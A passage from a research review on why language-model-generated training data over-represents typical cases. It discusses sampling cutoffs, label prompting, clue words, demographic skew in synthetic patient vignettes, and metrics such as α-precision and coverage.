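One fault is in how the model ranks possible next tokens. The researchers took a partial text, tried many next tokens, let the model complete each version in the most probable way, and asked another model whether the result was acceptable. In a story-writing task with a Qwen3.5 model, acceptable tokens were scattered far down the ranking among unacceptable ones. A cutoff loose enough to keep the rare acceptable tokens therefore also keeps many unacceptable ones. Larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better.

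The other fault is that probability falls too steeply from one rank to the next. Suppose only the two most probable next tokens are acceptable, and each token is r times as probable as the one ranked above it. The unacceptable tokens then have a total probability of r². To keep that at 1 percent, r must be 0.1, so the probability is split about 91 to 9 between the two acceptable tokens. A text with ten such choices has 1,024 acceptable versions, but the output is only about as varied as an even choice among 21 versions. Nearly one text in ten would still contain an unacceptable token.

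Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general form of this result. They define diversity as the effective number of acceptable answers divided by the actual number. If probabilities fall geometrically at each step, diversity shrinks exponentially with the number of choices at any temperature that keeps nearly all output acceptable.

To test how much a better cutoff could help, they also replaced the cutoff, for the first two tokens only, with their own record of which tokens led to acceptable text. With this record, the average diversity of meaning was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. Each rule used its best settings among those that kept at least 80 percent of the output acceptable. The reported spread around these averages was 0.12 to 0.15, which makes their ordering less certain.

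In simple tasks, a model can rank tokens correctly. When Llama 3.1 8B named random US states, a cutoff that kept exactly the right number of tokens at each step achieved perfect validity and diversity. But no operator knows the right number of tokens to keep at each step when generating toxic comments.

The definition of diversity assumes that all acceptable answers are equally desirable. This makes sense for picking random states, but not for training data that should match a forum, because equal shares of every subtype would mean far too many coded slurs.

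### Higher temperature and wrong labels

An operator could still raise the temperature and accept some bad texts. In *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023) tested this on eight classification tasks, including film-review sentiment, clickbait and emotions in tweets. They generated texts with a GPT-3 model at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3, and also tried "logit suppression", which lowers the probability of tokens that are already frequent in the generated set. They then trained BERT classifiers on the generated texts and tested them on examples from the original datasets.

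High temperature and suppression each made the texts more varied but reduced the share that matched the requested label, and suppression reduced it more. Even so, each method on its own improved the models trained on the texts, so the added variety outweighed the added errors. Using both was no better than using high temperature alone.

Correcting the labels made the variety more useful. When Chung and colleagues relabelled every text in the sets generated with both methods, the student models' accuracy rose by 14.4 percentage points. When they checked only 180 texts and trained simple classifiers to extend the corrections to the rest, the student models outperformed GPT-3 prompted with a few examples.

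In seven of the eight tasks, a classifier trained on the original dataset made these corrections in place of a human checker, and in the other task GPT-3 did. The corrections therefore gave the students some of what the checker had learned from natural data. An operator without such data would have to get that information from people. The checker can also be wrong about unusual texts. If its training data had never included "tourists" as a slur, it would count a correctly labelled comment that used the word this way as an error and change the label to "acceptable". Relabelling helped on balance, but some of the measured drop in label accuracy at high temperatures may come from atypical examples with correct labels.

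### Writing to a label

Prompting with a label can change the mix of examples. *Fabricator* (2023) describes a toolkit with separate workflows for generating text to fit a label and for labelling existing text. In the first workflow, a hostile joke between friends enters the dataset only if the generator writes it when asked for a toxic or an acceptable comment.

This doesn't have to exclude the joke. A generator with accurate probabilities would write a text x for a label y in the proportions

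p(x | y) ∝ p(x) p(y | x)

where p(x) is how common the text is on the forum and p(y | x) is the share of moderators who would give it that label. If half of the moderators call the joke toxic, half of its occurrences belong with the toxic comments and half with the acceptable ones. As long as the operator requests the two labels in their natural proportions, the joke keeps its natural share of the whole set.

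But developers train assistants to satisfy requests, and an open insult satisfies a request for a toxic comment more clearly than an ambiguous joke does. This can be modeled by raising the factor p(y | x) to a power k above 1. With an invented value of k = 5, the joke's factor drops from 0.5 to 0.03, while the factor for a coded slur that 98 percent of moderators call toxic drops only from 0.98 to 0.90. In this model, label prompts mainly remove borderline comments, whereas low temperatures and cutoffs mainly remove rare ones.

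The same pressure would favour words that announce the label. A student could then learn to recognise those words instead of the category.

### Words that give the label away

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found such words in data for natural language inference. In this task, a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the same instructions that crowd workers had followed to write the SNLI dataset. Both the workers and the models wrote a hypothesis for each label.

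A classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than chance, which is about 33 percent. Such a classifier reached 72 percent on SNLI, so people also leave clues when they write a hypothesis to fit a label. On the generated sets, it reached 86 to 96 percent. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times to contradict premises. A simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60 percent on every generated set, but with ten words from SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

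A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 88 percent on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72 percent on SNLI's. GPT-4 seems to have used many of the same clues as the crowd workers, but more consistently, which is what typicality bias would look like in this task. The labels were good. The researchers agreed with 94.3 percent of them in a sample of GPT-4's pairs and 92.7 percent in a sample from SNLI.

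People and models followed the same instructions, so writing examples to fit a label cannot alone explain the gap between them. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.75 and a top-p of 0.9, which may have made their most common phrases even more frequent.

Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024), in *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tried hiding the label. They had GPT-3.5 imitate the BoolQ dataset by writing passages, each with a question whose answer had to be "true" or "false". Words such as "only" or "significant" gave away the answers to some questions, for example one about whether a mission involved "only" one rover. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 rephrase each question as a search query without telling it the answer. The table gives the student's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) and the number of questions per thousand that contained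 a clue word.

| Prompt | Clue questions before | Clue questions after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random topic, no examples | 230 | 208 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| One example | 131 | 74 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Three examples | 90 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Five examples | 57 | 28 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

A student trained on 1,000 natural examples also scored 0.77, so training on the rephrased topic-based questions worked as well as training on natural data. Li and colleagues conclude that the clue words had taught students to look for keywords instead of reading the passage. But the counts of clue questions don't fit this explanation well. The largest improvement came with almost no change in the number of clue questions, and students trained on the sets that lost the highest proportion of them got slightly worse. Rephrasing also made the questions sound like search queries, so the students may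 have improved because the style was closer to BoolQ's.

A prompt that specified the answer but gave no topic or example produced only 11 clue questions per thousand, compared with 31 in natural data. A label prompt can therefore produce far more clue questions than natural data or fewer, depending on what else it contains.

### The text or the label

A different experiment kept the generated text and changed the labels. *Generate, Annotate, and Learn* (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to write text for a given label. It compared this text with text that GPT-2 wrote without a label and that a classifier labelled afterwards. The students trained on both the generated text and the original human-labelled data.

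On film-review sentiment, the student scored 94.8 with no generated data, 92.9 with generated text that kept its requested labels, and 95.4 when the classifier relabelled that same text. Text written without a label gave about the same score, 95.3. On judging whether sentences are grammatical, the student scored 63.6 with no generated data, 58.4 with the requested labels, 65.2 after relabelling, and 65.1 with text written without a label. Two other tasks showed the same pattern.

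In this experiment, the requested labels caused the damage. The text written for them was as useful as any other, which counts against the idea that writing to a label necessarily produces worse text. However, GPT-2 had learned from natural examples of each category and had no training as an assistant, so it was less likely to exaggerate the label. The original data in the mix could also have supplied any borderline cases that the generated text lacked.

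The claim that label prompts remove borderline cases is still a hypothesis, because Proebsting and Poliak counted clue words and the other two studies measured how well students performed. A direct test would have one generator write comments with and without a requested label, at the same settings, and several moderators judge both sets.

### Toxic comments written on request

The closest evidence for the forum example comes from Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*. They trained student models to rewrite toxic comments politely, which requires pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. They produced the toxic half by giving neutral sentences to versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito that they had altered to prevent refusals, and compared the results with toxic sentences written by people.

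The human set contained 390 different insults, and the generated sets contained between 293 and 386. The sets differed much more in how often the most common words appeared, and a count of distinct insults would not show most of this skew. In the human set, the most frequent swear word occurred 6,080 times and the second 3,328 times. In the set generated by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the most frequent occurred 15,413 times and the second 3,297 times.

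The prompt included an instruction to add profanity if possible, which explains some of the excess swearing but not why one word dominated. The sampling rule may have contributed. Pletenev and colleagues set min-p to 0.1 to increase variety, but this setting removes any token less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one.

Students trained on human data scored 0.481 on a combined measure of politeness, preserved meaning and fluency, while those trained on generated toxic versions of the same dataset's neutral sentences scored 0.428 to 0.459. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the gap to the generated text's narrow vocabulary, and report a clear correlation between the number of distinct insults in a training set and the number that the student failed to remove. Their figures don't support this explanation, because the correlation is only about −0.1 across all eleven training sets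 and slightly positive among the ten generated ones. The student trained on the fewest distinct insults left 37 in its output, which was one of the better results.

### Filtering by confidence

A common way to filter generated text is to keep only the examples for which a classifier gives the requested label a high probability, such as 0.9 or more. Suppose 30 percent of the generated comments are borderline, and the filter keeps 10 percent of these and 95 percent of the clear ones. Out of 1,000 comments, 30 borderline and 665 clear ones remain, so the borderline share falls from 30 percent to about 4 percent.

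A filter that removes unusual cases may be working as intended. A classifier that matched the moderators perfectly would give the hostile joke a score of 0.5 and the coded slur 0.98, so a threshold of 0.9 would remove the joke and keep the slur. If the classifier hadn't learned the code, the filter would remove the slur too. Comments with wrong labels can get the same low scores, so raising the threshold removes all of them.

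The pass rates in this example are invented, and the available measurements cover student models rather than borderline cases. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) studied language models that label existing text. One remedy removed labels the model was uncertain about, and another combined several annotations of the same text. These remedies closed only 60 to 75 percent of the performance gap between students trained on model labels and those trained on human labels. Filtering can therefore help, but this result doesn't show whether missing borderline cases account for the rest of the gap.

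Chung and colleagues tested a filter meant to remove generated texts that were off topic or fitted none of the labels. One researcher checked 360 texts per task, and in the four tasks where unsuitable texts were common enough, a classifier trained on these judgments filtered the rest. The filter removed very little from sets generated at low temperature without suppression. It removed more from the varied sets, which tended to raise label accuracy slightly and reduce variety but did not consistently improve student accuracy. The researchers suspect that the filter removed examples near the boundary between labels, but they did not count them.

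A strict filter can remove the rare comments that a high temperature was meant to produce. An operator who raises the temperature to get rare comments also gets more errors, and tightening the filter to remove those errors also removes many of the rare comments. Relabelling avoids this loss because it keeps every text in the set.

A single label, even when corrected, doesn't show that the moderators disagreed over the joke, but a classifier's probabilities can preserve some of that uncertainty. In *Generate, Annotate, and Learn*, student models trained on the classifier's probabilities scored higher on all four tasks than those trained on only its most probable label, by 0.3 to 2.1 points.

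## Generated cases compared with known real-world frequencies

Sharpening, cutoffs and filters can all remove unusual cases, but to tell how many coded slurs are missing from a generated set, someone must first count those on the forum. Medical cases are a better test because researchers have already counted how many patients with a given disease are women, or Black, and anyone can compare a generated set of patients with those figures.

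### GPT-4's patients

In *Coding Inequity* (2023), Zack, Lehman and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients with each of 18 conditions. They ran ten similar prompts five times each per condition, which gave 50 vignettes per condition and 900 in total. One prompt began "Compose a brief presentation of a patient presenting with" the condition, then requested the patient's demographic details and medical history.

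All 50 patients that GPT-4 generated with multiple sclerosis were women, and so were all 50 with rheumatoid arthritis. In the US, women make up about 76 percent of patients with multiple sclerosis and 74 percent of those with rheumatoid arthritis. If GPT-4 had generated women at the real rate, the chance that all 50 multiple sclerosis patients would be women was about one in a million. Of the 50 patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease of the lungs and other organs, 49 were Black women. Only about a third of US patients with sarcoidosis are Black.

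For conditions that affect the sexes about equally, such as COVID-19, GPT-4 wrote mostly about men. Hispanic and Asian patients were generally underrepresented, but they were overrepresented in the vignettes about hepatitis B and tuberculosis, two diseases often associated with them.

Three of the prompts encouraged textbook cases, one with the phrase "a typical patient" and two by presenting the user as a medical educator. But those three produced only 15 of the 50 vignettes for each condition, so they cannot explain a count of 49 or 50. The sampling temperature of 0.7 doesn't explain it either, because if a single draw decided the patient's sex, that temperature would raise a 76 percent share of women to only about 84 percent.

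### The same test with reasoning models

*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two early-2025 models that work through intermediate steps before answering. The study kept the 18 conditions, used ten prompt variations, specified a US population and ran each prompt 100 times per condition with each model, for 36,000 vignettes in total. The table gives errors in percentage points, calculated as the generated share minus the actual share.

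| Measure | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes per condition | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Median error, share of Black patients | +15 | +44 | +31 |
| Conditions with an error above 20 points for at least one race | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with an error above 20 points for sex | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The newer models did no better overall. Errors also varied widely around the medians, with o3-mini's error for Black patients ranging from −12 to +75 points across conditions. The comparison with GPT-4 is inexact because Docking and colleagues took its figures from the earlier study, where the prompts did not specify a country. They argue that specifying the US should have brought the newer models closer to US figures, which makes the lack of improvement more surprising.

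The new vignettes were not especially repetitive. On average, two vignettes from the same group shared 35 percent of their combined vocabulary, and fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs were near-duplicates. Checking only for repeated text would not have revealed the skew.

Docking and colleagues also read R1's reasoning for 20 of the vignettes. When choosing a patient's demographics, R1 used phrases such as "more prevalent in" but gave no actual rates. The researchers suggest that models may default to a prototypical case instead of a representative sample, and that explicit reasoning may strengthen this tendency. Twenty vignettes are too few to establish either point.

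### True tendency, false stereotype or default

Errors like these could arise in three ways. The generator may exaggerate a true tendency, for example by making every patient with a disease found mostly in women female. It may repeat a false stereotype that links a disease to a group no more likely than others to have it. Or it may use the same default patient for any disease when the prompt doesn't specify sex, age or race.

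The multiple sclerosis vignettes look like exaggeration, and sharpening is one way to produce it. If the generator started from the actual split between women and men, an exponent γ would raise the odds to the power γ, so

γ = log(generated odds) / log(actual odds)

Seven open models from the Qwen, Llama 2 and Yi families, with 1.8 to 34 billion parameters, each wrote 1,000 synthetic health records for each of 20 diseases. The table shows the formula's results for five of these diseases, using records from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The generated percentages don't add up to 100 because some records left out the patient's sex.

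| Disease | Actual women / men (%) | Generated women / men (%) | γ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lupus | 89.3 / 10.7 | 97.9 / 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 75.8 / 24.2 | 97.3 / 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Major depression | 63.3 / 36.7 | 98.5 / 0.6 | 9.4 |
| Hypertension | 47.8 / 52.2 | 1.7 / 97.3 | 46 |
| Huntington disease | 50 / 50 | 24.2 / 75.1 | none works |

No single exponent fits. The values are rough, because they depend on a few men or women in each thousand records, but the difference between 2.5 and 46 is far too large to be noise. Huntington disease affects the sexes equally, so no amount of sharpening would favour either one. Yet men made up 62 to 91 percent of the records from each of the seven models.

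Sharpening could still be happening if it acts on the mix of patients in the training text rather than the mix in clinics. Case reports and health articles may describe men with hypertension more often than women. This can't be tested with the epidemiological figures, because they describe patients and not the text written about them.

A male default would explain the hypertension and Huntington records more simply. A rule of always choosing the majority sex would do the same for hypertension, since 52 percent of those patients are men. The diseases in this set do not separate the two explanations well, because men are half the patients or slightly more in every disease where the sexes are nearly equal. The next-highest share of women is 63 percent, for depression. A disease with 52 percent women would be a better test, because a majority rule would produce women and a male default would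 produce men.

Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, had two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-mini, play 250 UK patients each, with no instructions about age, sex or ethnicity. Among the patients whose sex could be inferred from their first name, men made up 64.7 percent of GPT-3.5's and 92.8 percent of GPT-4-mini's. The study's benchmark was the 2021 census of England and Wales, in which women were a narrow majority, at 51 percent. A model that always chose the majority sex would have generated women, so the results suggest that these two models default to men.

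The default patient was also middle-aged. Neither model produced anyone under 25, although 29 percent of the population is that young. GPT-3.5's oldest patient was 47 and GPT-4-mini's was 56. About 59 percent of GPT-3.5's patients were between 35 and 39, and 71 percent of GPT-4-mini's were between 45 and 49, although each of these age groups makes up less than 7 percent of the population. Older people generally need more medical care, so a comparison with actual patients would probably show that the models underrepresent them even more.

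Part of this default may come from the patients' names. GPT-4-mini named 186 of its 250 patients John, gave 211 the surname Smith, and used only nine full names in all. "John Smith" is a common placeholder for an unnamed person, so some patients may be male because the model used that name.

Veenhuizen and O'Malley ran GPT-3.5's patient names through a tool that estimates ethnicity from names. The tool classed 74.4 percent of the patients as White British, exactly the share in the census, but placed none in any of the Asian or Black groups, which together make up more than a tenth of the population. A generated set can therefore have the right share of its largest group and still lack several smaller ones. GPT-4-mini produced too few different names for the tool to give an estimate.

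A wholly false stereotype is harder to show, because most of the exaggerated associations have some basis. The closest case is race in the hypertension records. In the reference figures, Black people make up 14.7 percent of US patients with hypertension, only slightly above their share of the population. They made up 77 percent of patients in the records from the largest Yi model and 72 percent in those from the larger Llama 2 model, but only 1.1 percent in those from the smaller Yi model. The direction of the error therefore depended on the generator as well as the disease.

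A default cannot explain every racial difference. In another test, Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 the patient's race and sex and asked for likely diagnoses. One case described a sexually active teenager with a sore throat, for whom the experts' first choice was glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked it first for every white patient, but for only 84 percent of Black men and 64 percent of Hispanic and Asian men. When it did not, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. The prompt stated the patient's race and sex, so GPT-4 had no need for a default and must have linked race with the diagnosis. Zack and colleagues note that some such links may reflect real differences in prevalence, so this one could exaggerate a real difference or simply be false.

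### A distinctive trait may be uncommon

The sarcoidosis vignettes don't fit the usual picture of typicality bias. Two-thirds of US patients with sarcoidosis are not Black, so Black patients are a minority. The disease is distinctive because Black people make up a larger share of its patients than of the population.

*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025), which concerns political stereotypes in language models, calls such a trait representative. It measures how representative a trait *a* is of a group G, compared with another group H, by the ratio

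R = p(a | G) / p(a | H)

A trait with a high ratio can still be rare. The paper cites findings that people's strongest stereotypes overstate traits that are distinctive of a group but rare within it. Its example is an ethnic group that others associate with dangerous behaviour, although nearly all members of every group are law-abiding.

To test whether a stereotype has a "kernel of truth", the paper uses a formula from Bordalo and colleagues, in which the believed average of a group moves away from the average of the comparison group:

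believed average of G = (1 + δ) × actual average of G − δ × actual average of H

If δ is above zero, the belief is right about the direction of the difference but overstates its size. For sarcoidosis, about 33 percent of patients are Black, compared with about 13 percent of the US population, so R is about 2.5. Raising the share to the 98 percent in GPT-4's vignettes would require a δ of about 3.3, which would overstate the real difference more than fourfold. This calculation uses a model of human belief and doesn't show that GPT-4 works the same way.

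Exaggerating contrasts and sharpening have the same effect when the distinctive trait is also the most common one, as with being female among people with multiple sclerosis, but they can have opposite effects when it is not. Suppose 10 percent of a forum's toxic comments contain a threat, compared with 0.1 percent of its acceptable ones. Sharpening the forum's own mix would make threats rarer among the generated toxic comments, because 90 percent of the real ones contain none. Exaggerating contrasts would make threats more common, because they appear 100 times as often in toxic comments as in acceptable ones.

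The shortage of men with multiple sclerosis is typicality bias, but the surplus of Black patients with sarcoidosis is a different kind of error. Although both sets of vignettes look stereotyped, calling both errors "too typical" hides this difference.

### Category members that models and people name

Outside medicine, the best reference is often what people name when asked for a member of a category. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) ran 96 short prompts eight times each on 105 models, from GPT-3.5 to releases from autumn 2026. One prompt was "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first member that US undergraduates had listed around 2004.

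The most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' responses on average, compared with 36 percent of people's. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. The two exceptions, occupations and countries, are both included in the table.

| Category and answer | People (%) | Models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree: oak | 31 | 95 |
| Fruit: orange | 14 | 0.4 |
| Vegetable: tomato | 11 | 0.2 |
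| Occupation: doctor | 33 | 32 |
| Country: United States | 66 | 0.2 |

Models almost never answered "orange", even though it is a common fruit that one person in seven names first. The country result has a different cause, since most of the students named their own country and a model has no country of its own.

People listed as many members of each category as they could, while models gave only one word. The pooled figures also combine differences between models with repeated answers from the same model. For the 14 categories with full human data, Parikh therefore counted only each model's most frequent answer. The top answer still took 75 percent of the models' votes, compared with 34 percent of people's. The models and people shared a top answer in only 5 of these categories, so the models were not just repeating the human favourite more often.

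Word frequency doesn't explain the favourites either. The top answer had the highest word frequency of all the models' answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it accounted for 4 of 828 vegetable answers, while "carrot" accounted for 92 percent. If the models had drawn from their pooled answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have averaged 12 percent of answers instead of 63 percent.

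How often a model gives the same answer can depend heavily on the prompt's wording and on the model itself. "Diamond" made up 30 percent of answers to a prompt for a gemstone, but 88 percent of answers to a prompt for "a precious stone". One version of DeepSeek's V3 model gave the same answer eight times out of eight in 35 categories, while a later version did so in only 7. The average across 105 models therefore may not apply to the one a developer is using.

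Parikh also compared each of 25 models with reasoning on and off, which tests the effect of reasoning more directly than comparing R1 with GPT-4. For 22 of them, the answers were closer to those of other models when reasoning was on. This fits the suggestion by Docking and colleagues that reasoning strengthens stereotyped choices, although naming a tree is a very different task from inventing a patient.

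Asking a model for a whole list can give a very different result from asking for one example. Pedrotti and colleagues also compared their models' lists of everyday things, such as kinds of dog or orchid, with lists from 365 Italian speakers. They ranked answers by how readily people or models produced them. Even the best model matched at most 24 percent of people's top five answers. Many of the models' answers were real members of the category that people had not ranked near the top, rather than more typical ones. For orchids, Llama-3.1-70B listed 26 real kinds, while people listed five. A model that can list many uncommon members of a category can therefore still give the same one whenever it is asked for a single example.

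None of these lists measures how often things occur in the world. The students' answers show only which trees came to mind first, and oaks are not 31 percent of actual trees. The comparison shows how a generator differs from people asked to write examples, as the crowd workers were for SNLI, but not how far either is from natural data.

### From demographics to the content of a category

Race and sex are easy to count, but they are a small part of what makes a text a good example of its category. A student model that recognises multiple sclerosis in clinical notes needs to learn from symptoms, test results and the course of the disease. None of the medical comparisons counted how often these occurred in the generated cases. Symptoms can vary widely or not at all whatever the sex ratio, so a set with the right share of men could still give every patient the same textbook symptoms.

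The demographic results show that a generator can leave out a large minority. Men are about a quarter of people with multiple sclerosis, yet GPT-4 produced none in 50 vignettes. This result may not carry over to symptoms. A patient's sex is a choice between a few short words, much like a random number or the name of a tree, and generators concentrate heavily on one answer in such choices. Symptoms are described over several sentences and in many combinations, which gives the generator more ways to vary them. If they did follow the same pattern as sex, a presentation seen in 5 percent of patients would have little chance of appearing.

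Demographic skew may also be easier to correct than a shortage of unusual cases. A developer who knows that a quarter of patients are men can specify a man in a quarter of the prompts. To do the same for an unusual presentation, the developer must know that it exists and how common it is. For coded slurs on a forum, perhaps only the forum's regular users know this.

A more direct test would use a disease with published symptom frequencies. Some heart attacks, for example, occur without chest pain. A researcher could find the share of such patients in hospital data, generate a thousand heart attack notes from prompts that don't mention symptoms, and count how many describe a patient without chest pain. Specifying age and sex in the prompts, in the same proportions as among real patients, would keep the model's tendency to default to a certain age or sex from distorting the count.

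## Measuring how typical each example is

Records sometimes show how common a kind of example is. Hospitals, for instance, record which heart attack patients had no chest pain. But nobody publishes the share of a forum's toxic comments that are coded slurs. Without such figures, researchers compare the generated set with a sample of natural data. They can score each text by its probability under a language model, by its distance from other members of the category, or by how easily a student model learns it. They can also measure how much the two sets overlap. All of these measures only approximate typicality, and other properties of a text affect them too.

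### Probability under a base model

The simplest score needs only the text and a base model. It is the negative logarithm of the text's probability:

a(x) = −log p(x) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

A higher score means a less probable text. In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) gave Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, prompts to classify news articles, film reviews and questions, and used the score to measure how atypical each prompt was. A prompt containing a routine report that Delta Air Lines might file for bankruptcy scored 171.5, among the most typical 1 percent. Alpaca's answers were less accurate on improbable prompts, so the score does identify texts that are hard to classify.

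But length, misspellings and rare names raise the score too. Low sampling temperatures and cutoffs also favour probable tokens, so a generated set could score as more typical than the forum's comments even if it contained every kind of toxic comment in the right proportion.

The score also ignores the category, so the "tourists" comment would pass for typical. An obvious correction is to name the category in the prompt and subtract the text's general log-probability. For a model with consistent probabilities, this gives

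log p(x | toxic) − log p(x) = log p(toxic | x) − log p(toxic)

The right-hand side measures how strongly the text indicates toxicity, so it captures membership in the category rather than typicality. For a model that agreed with the forum's moderators, an open insult that all of them call toxic and a coded slur that 98 percent call toxic would differ by only 0.02. The slur and the hostile joke, which half of them call toxic, would differ by 0.67. The corrected score can therefore find borderline comments, but it barely distinguishes atypical comments from typical ones.

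### Distance from the centre of the category

An embedding model turns a text x into a list of numbers φ(x), and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average of the lists for all natural examples with label y is the centre μ_y, and a text's distance from this centre is its score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues refine this by fitting a bell-shaped cloud to each class, with the same spread Σ for all classes. Apart from a constant, the score for label y is

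a_y(x) = ½ (φ(x) − μ_y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_y)

so a departure from the centre counts for less in directions where examples already vary widely. They then take the lowest score over all labels, which suits their aim of finding inputs unlike anything in the training data. For a generated training set it would be misleading. A hostile joke labelled "toxic" would count as typical if it resembled friendly banter, so the score should use only the label that the example carries.

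Generated texts often lie closer together than human ones (*Human Texts Are Outliers*, 2025). *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that the ten main directions of variation accounted for 62 percent of the variance in models' mathematical reasoning errors, compared with 56 percent in people's.

However, generated texts can be repetitive and cluster tightly yet lie far from the centre of the natural data, as the lighthouse stories do. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), language models' essays formed a tight cluster in a region with no human essays. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) tested ways of adding texts to small classes. Texts from one language-model method gathered at the edge of the natural data, and those from another formed clumps outside it. This evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, but it points away from typicality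 bias.

Distance from a category's centre also doesn't distinguish atypical examples from borderline ones. *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (2026) treats documents far from their category's centre as likely boundary cases, on the grounds that they lie closer to competing categories. This holds only for documents that lie in the direction of another category. Suppose the toxic centre is at 0 on a line and the acceptable centre is at 10. A text at 5 is borderline, while a text at −5 is just as far from the toxic centre but even further from the acceptable one. Measuring both distances separates the two texts, unless the embedding model places them wrongly. If the embedding doesn't capture the forum's code, the "tourists" comment will land among harmless remarks about tourism.

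Some categories have no useful centre. For example, insults, threats and coded slurs in the same category may form separate groups, with their average in an empty region between them. Measuring the distance to the nearest few natural examples, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried, avoids this problem.

### How much natural data a generated set covers

Precision and recall compare two whole sets of embedded texts. Precision is the share of generated examples that fall within the range of the natural data, and recall is the share of natural examples that fall within the range of the generated data. Neither accounts for how common each kind of example is. If a generated set contains every kind of comment on the forum, both can equal 1 even if coded slurs are only a tenth as common as in the natural data.

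Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, replaced the full range with its most typical part. Let S_r(α) be the smallest region that holds a share α of the natural data, and S_g(β) the smallest region that holds a share β of the generated data. Then

α-precision: P_α = share of generated examples inside S_r(α)

β-recall: R_β = share of natural examples inside S_g(β)

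If the two distributions are identical, P_α = α and R_β = β at every level. Alaa and colleagues prove that the reverse also holds.

On the invented forum, open insults make up the most typical 70 percent of toxic comments. After sharpening at γ = 2, they make up 88 percent of the generated toxic comments, so P_α is 0.88 at α = 0.7. An α-precision above α is a sign of typicality bias. The region that holds 88 percent of the generated comments holds only 70 percent of the natural ones, so R_β is 0.70 at β = 0.88.

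Alaa and colleagues illustrate the advantage of the full curves with pictures of cats. One model mostly generates orange tabbies and underrepresents calicos. Another mostly generates caracals, which the paper treats as an exotic breed, but covers the full range of real cats. Ordinary precision and recall give the caracal model perfect scores, and only the full curves show its faults.

To summarise the precision curve in one number, they use

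IP = 1 − 2 ∫ |P_α − α| dα, with α running from 0 to 1

which equals 1 for a perfect match. The absolute value hides the direction of the error. If each type of toxic comment occupies an equally large region and its texts spread evenly over it, the sharpened mix of 88, 11 and 0.5 percent scores 0.81. A mix of 52 percent insults, 37 percent sneers and 11 percent coded slurs also scores 0.81, although it has more than twice as many coded slurs as the forum. Anyone testing for typicality bias should look at the curve itself or leave out the absolute value.

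The meaning of "typical" also depends on how a measure is implemented. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) computes α-precision with a common software package that measures distances from the centre of the real data. In that version, an example is typical if it is close to this single centre, a definition that fails for categories with several separate groups.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) showed in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that earlier versions of precision and recall were sensitive to outliers and could fail to detect that two distributions were identical. Coverage, their alternative to recall, is the share of natural examples that have at least one generated example no farther away than their k-th nearest natural neighbour.

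The size of the generated set can greatly change this count. For example, if k = 5 and the natural and generated sets are the same size, but the generated set has a tenth as many coded slurs, the neighbourhood of a natural coded slur extends to its fifth-nearest natural neighbour and contains half a generated comment on average. If the generated slurs fall at random among the natural ones, about 38 percent of these neighbourhoods contain at least one generated comment. Generating ten times as many comments with the same prompt raises this to about 97 percent, although the share of coded slurs in the generated set stays the same.

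Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such measures on artificial data with known answers. In the check closest to typicality bias, the real data had ten clusters, and the test gradually reduced the weight of nine of them in the generated data. Coverage and two other measures of diversity passed the main criterion, but the summary version of β-recall failed. All six diversity measures failed when the two sets differed in only one of many dimensions, because the identical dimensions masked the difference. A comment that is toxic because of a single coded word may be such a case.

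All the measures also changed with dataset size, and many still did at around 10,000 examples. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current measure can show whether a generated set is good in absolute terms, though they accept that an imperfect measure can be useful. Their checks used simple distributions instead of text, but *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes similar limits for text. Its estimates of how much human writing a model covers depend on the embedding, the size of the neighbourhoods and a finite human sample. Sentence embeddings may also miss meanings specific to a community, according to the paper.

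### Data maps

A data map shows how easily a student learns each example. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained a student for E epochs, each a full pass through the training set. After each epoch e, they recorded the probability pₑ that the student gave to the example's label. Confidence is the average of these probabilities and variability is their standard deviation:

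confidence: μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ

variability: σ = √[(1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)²]

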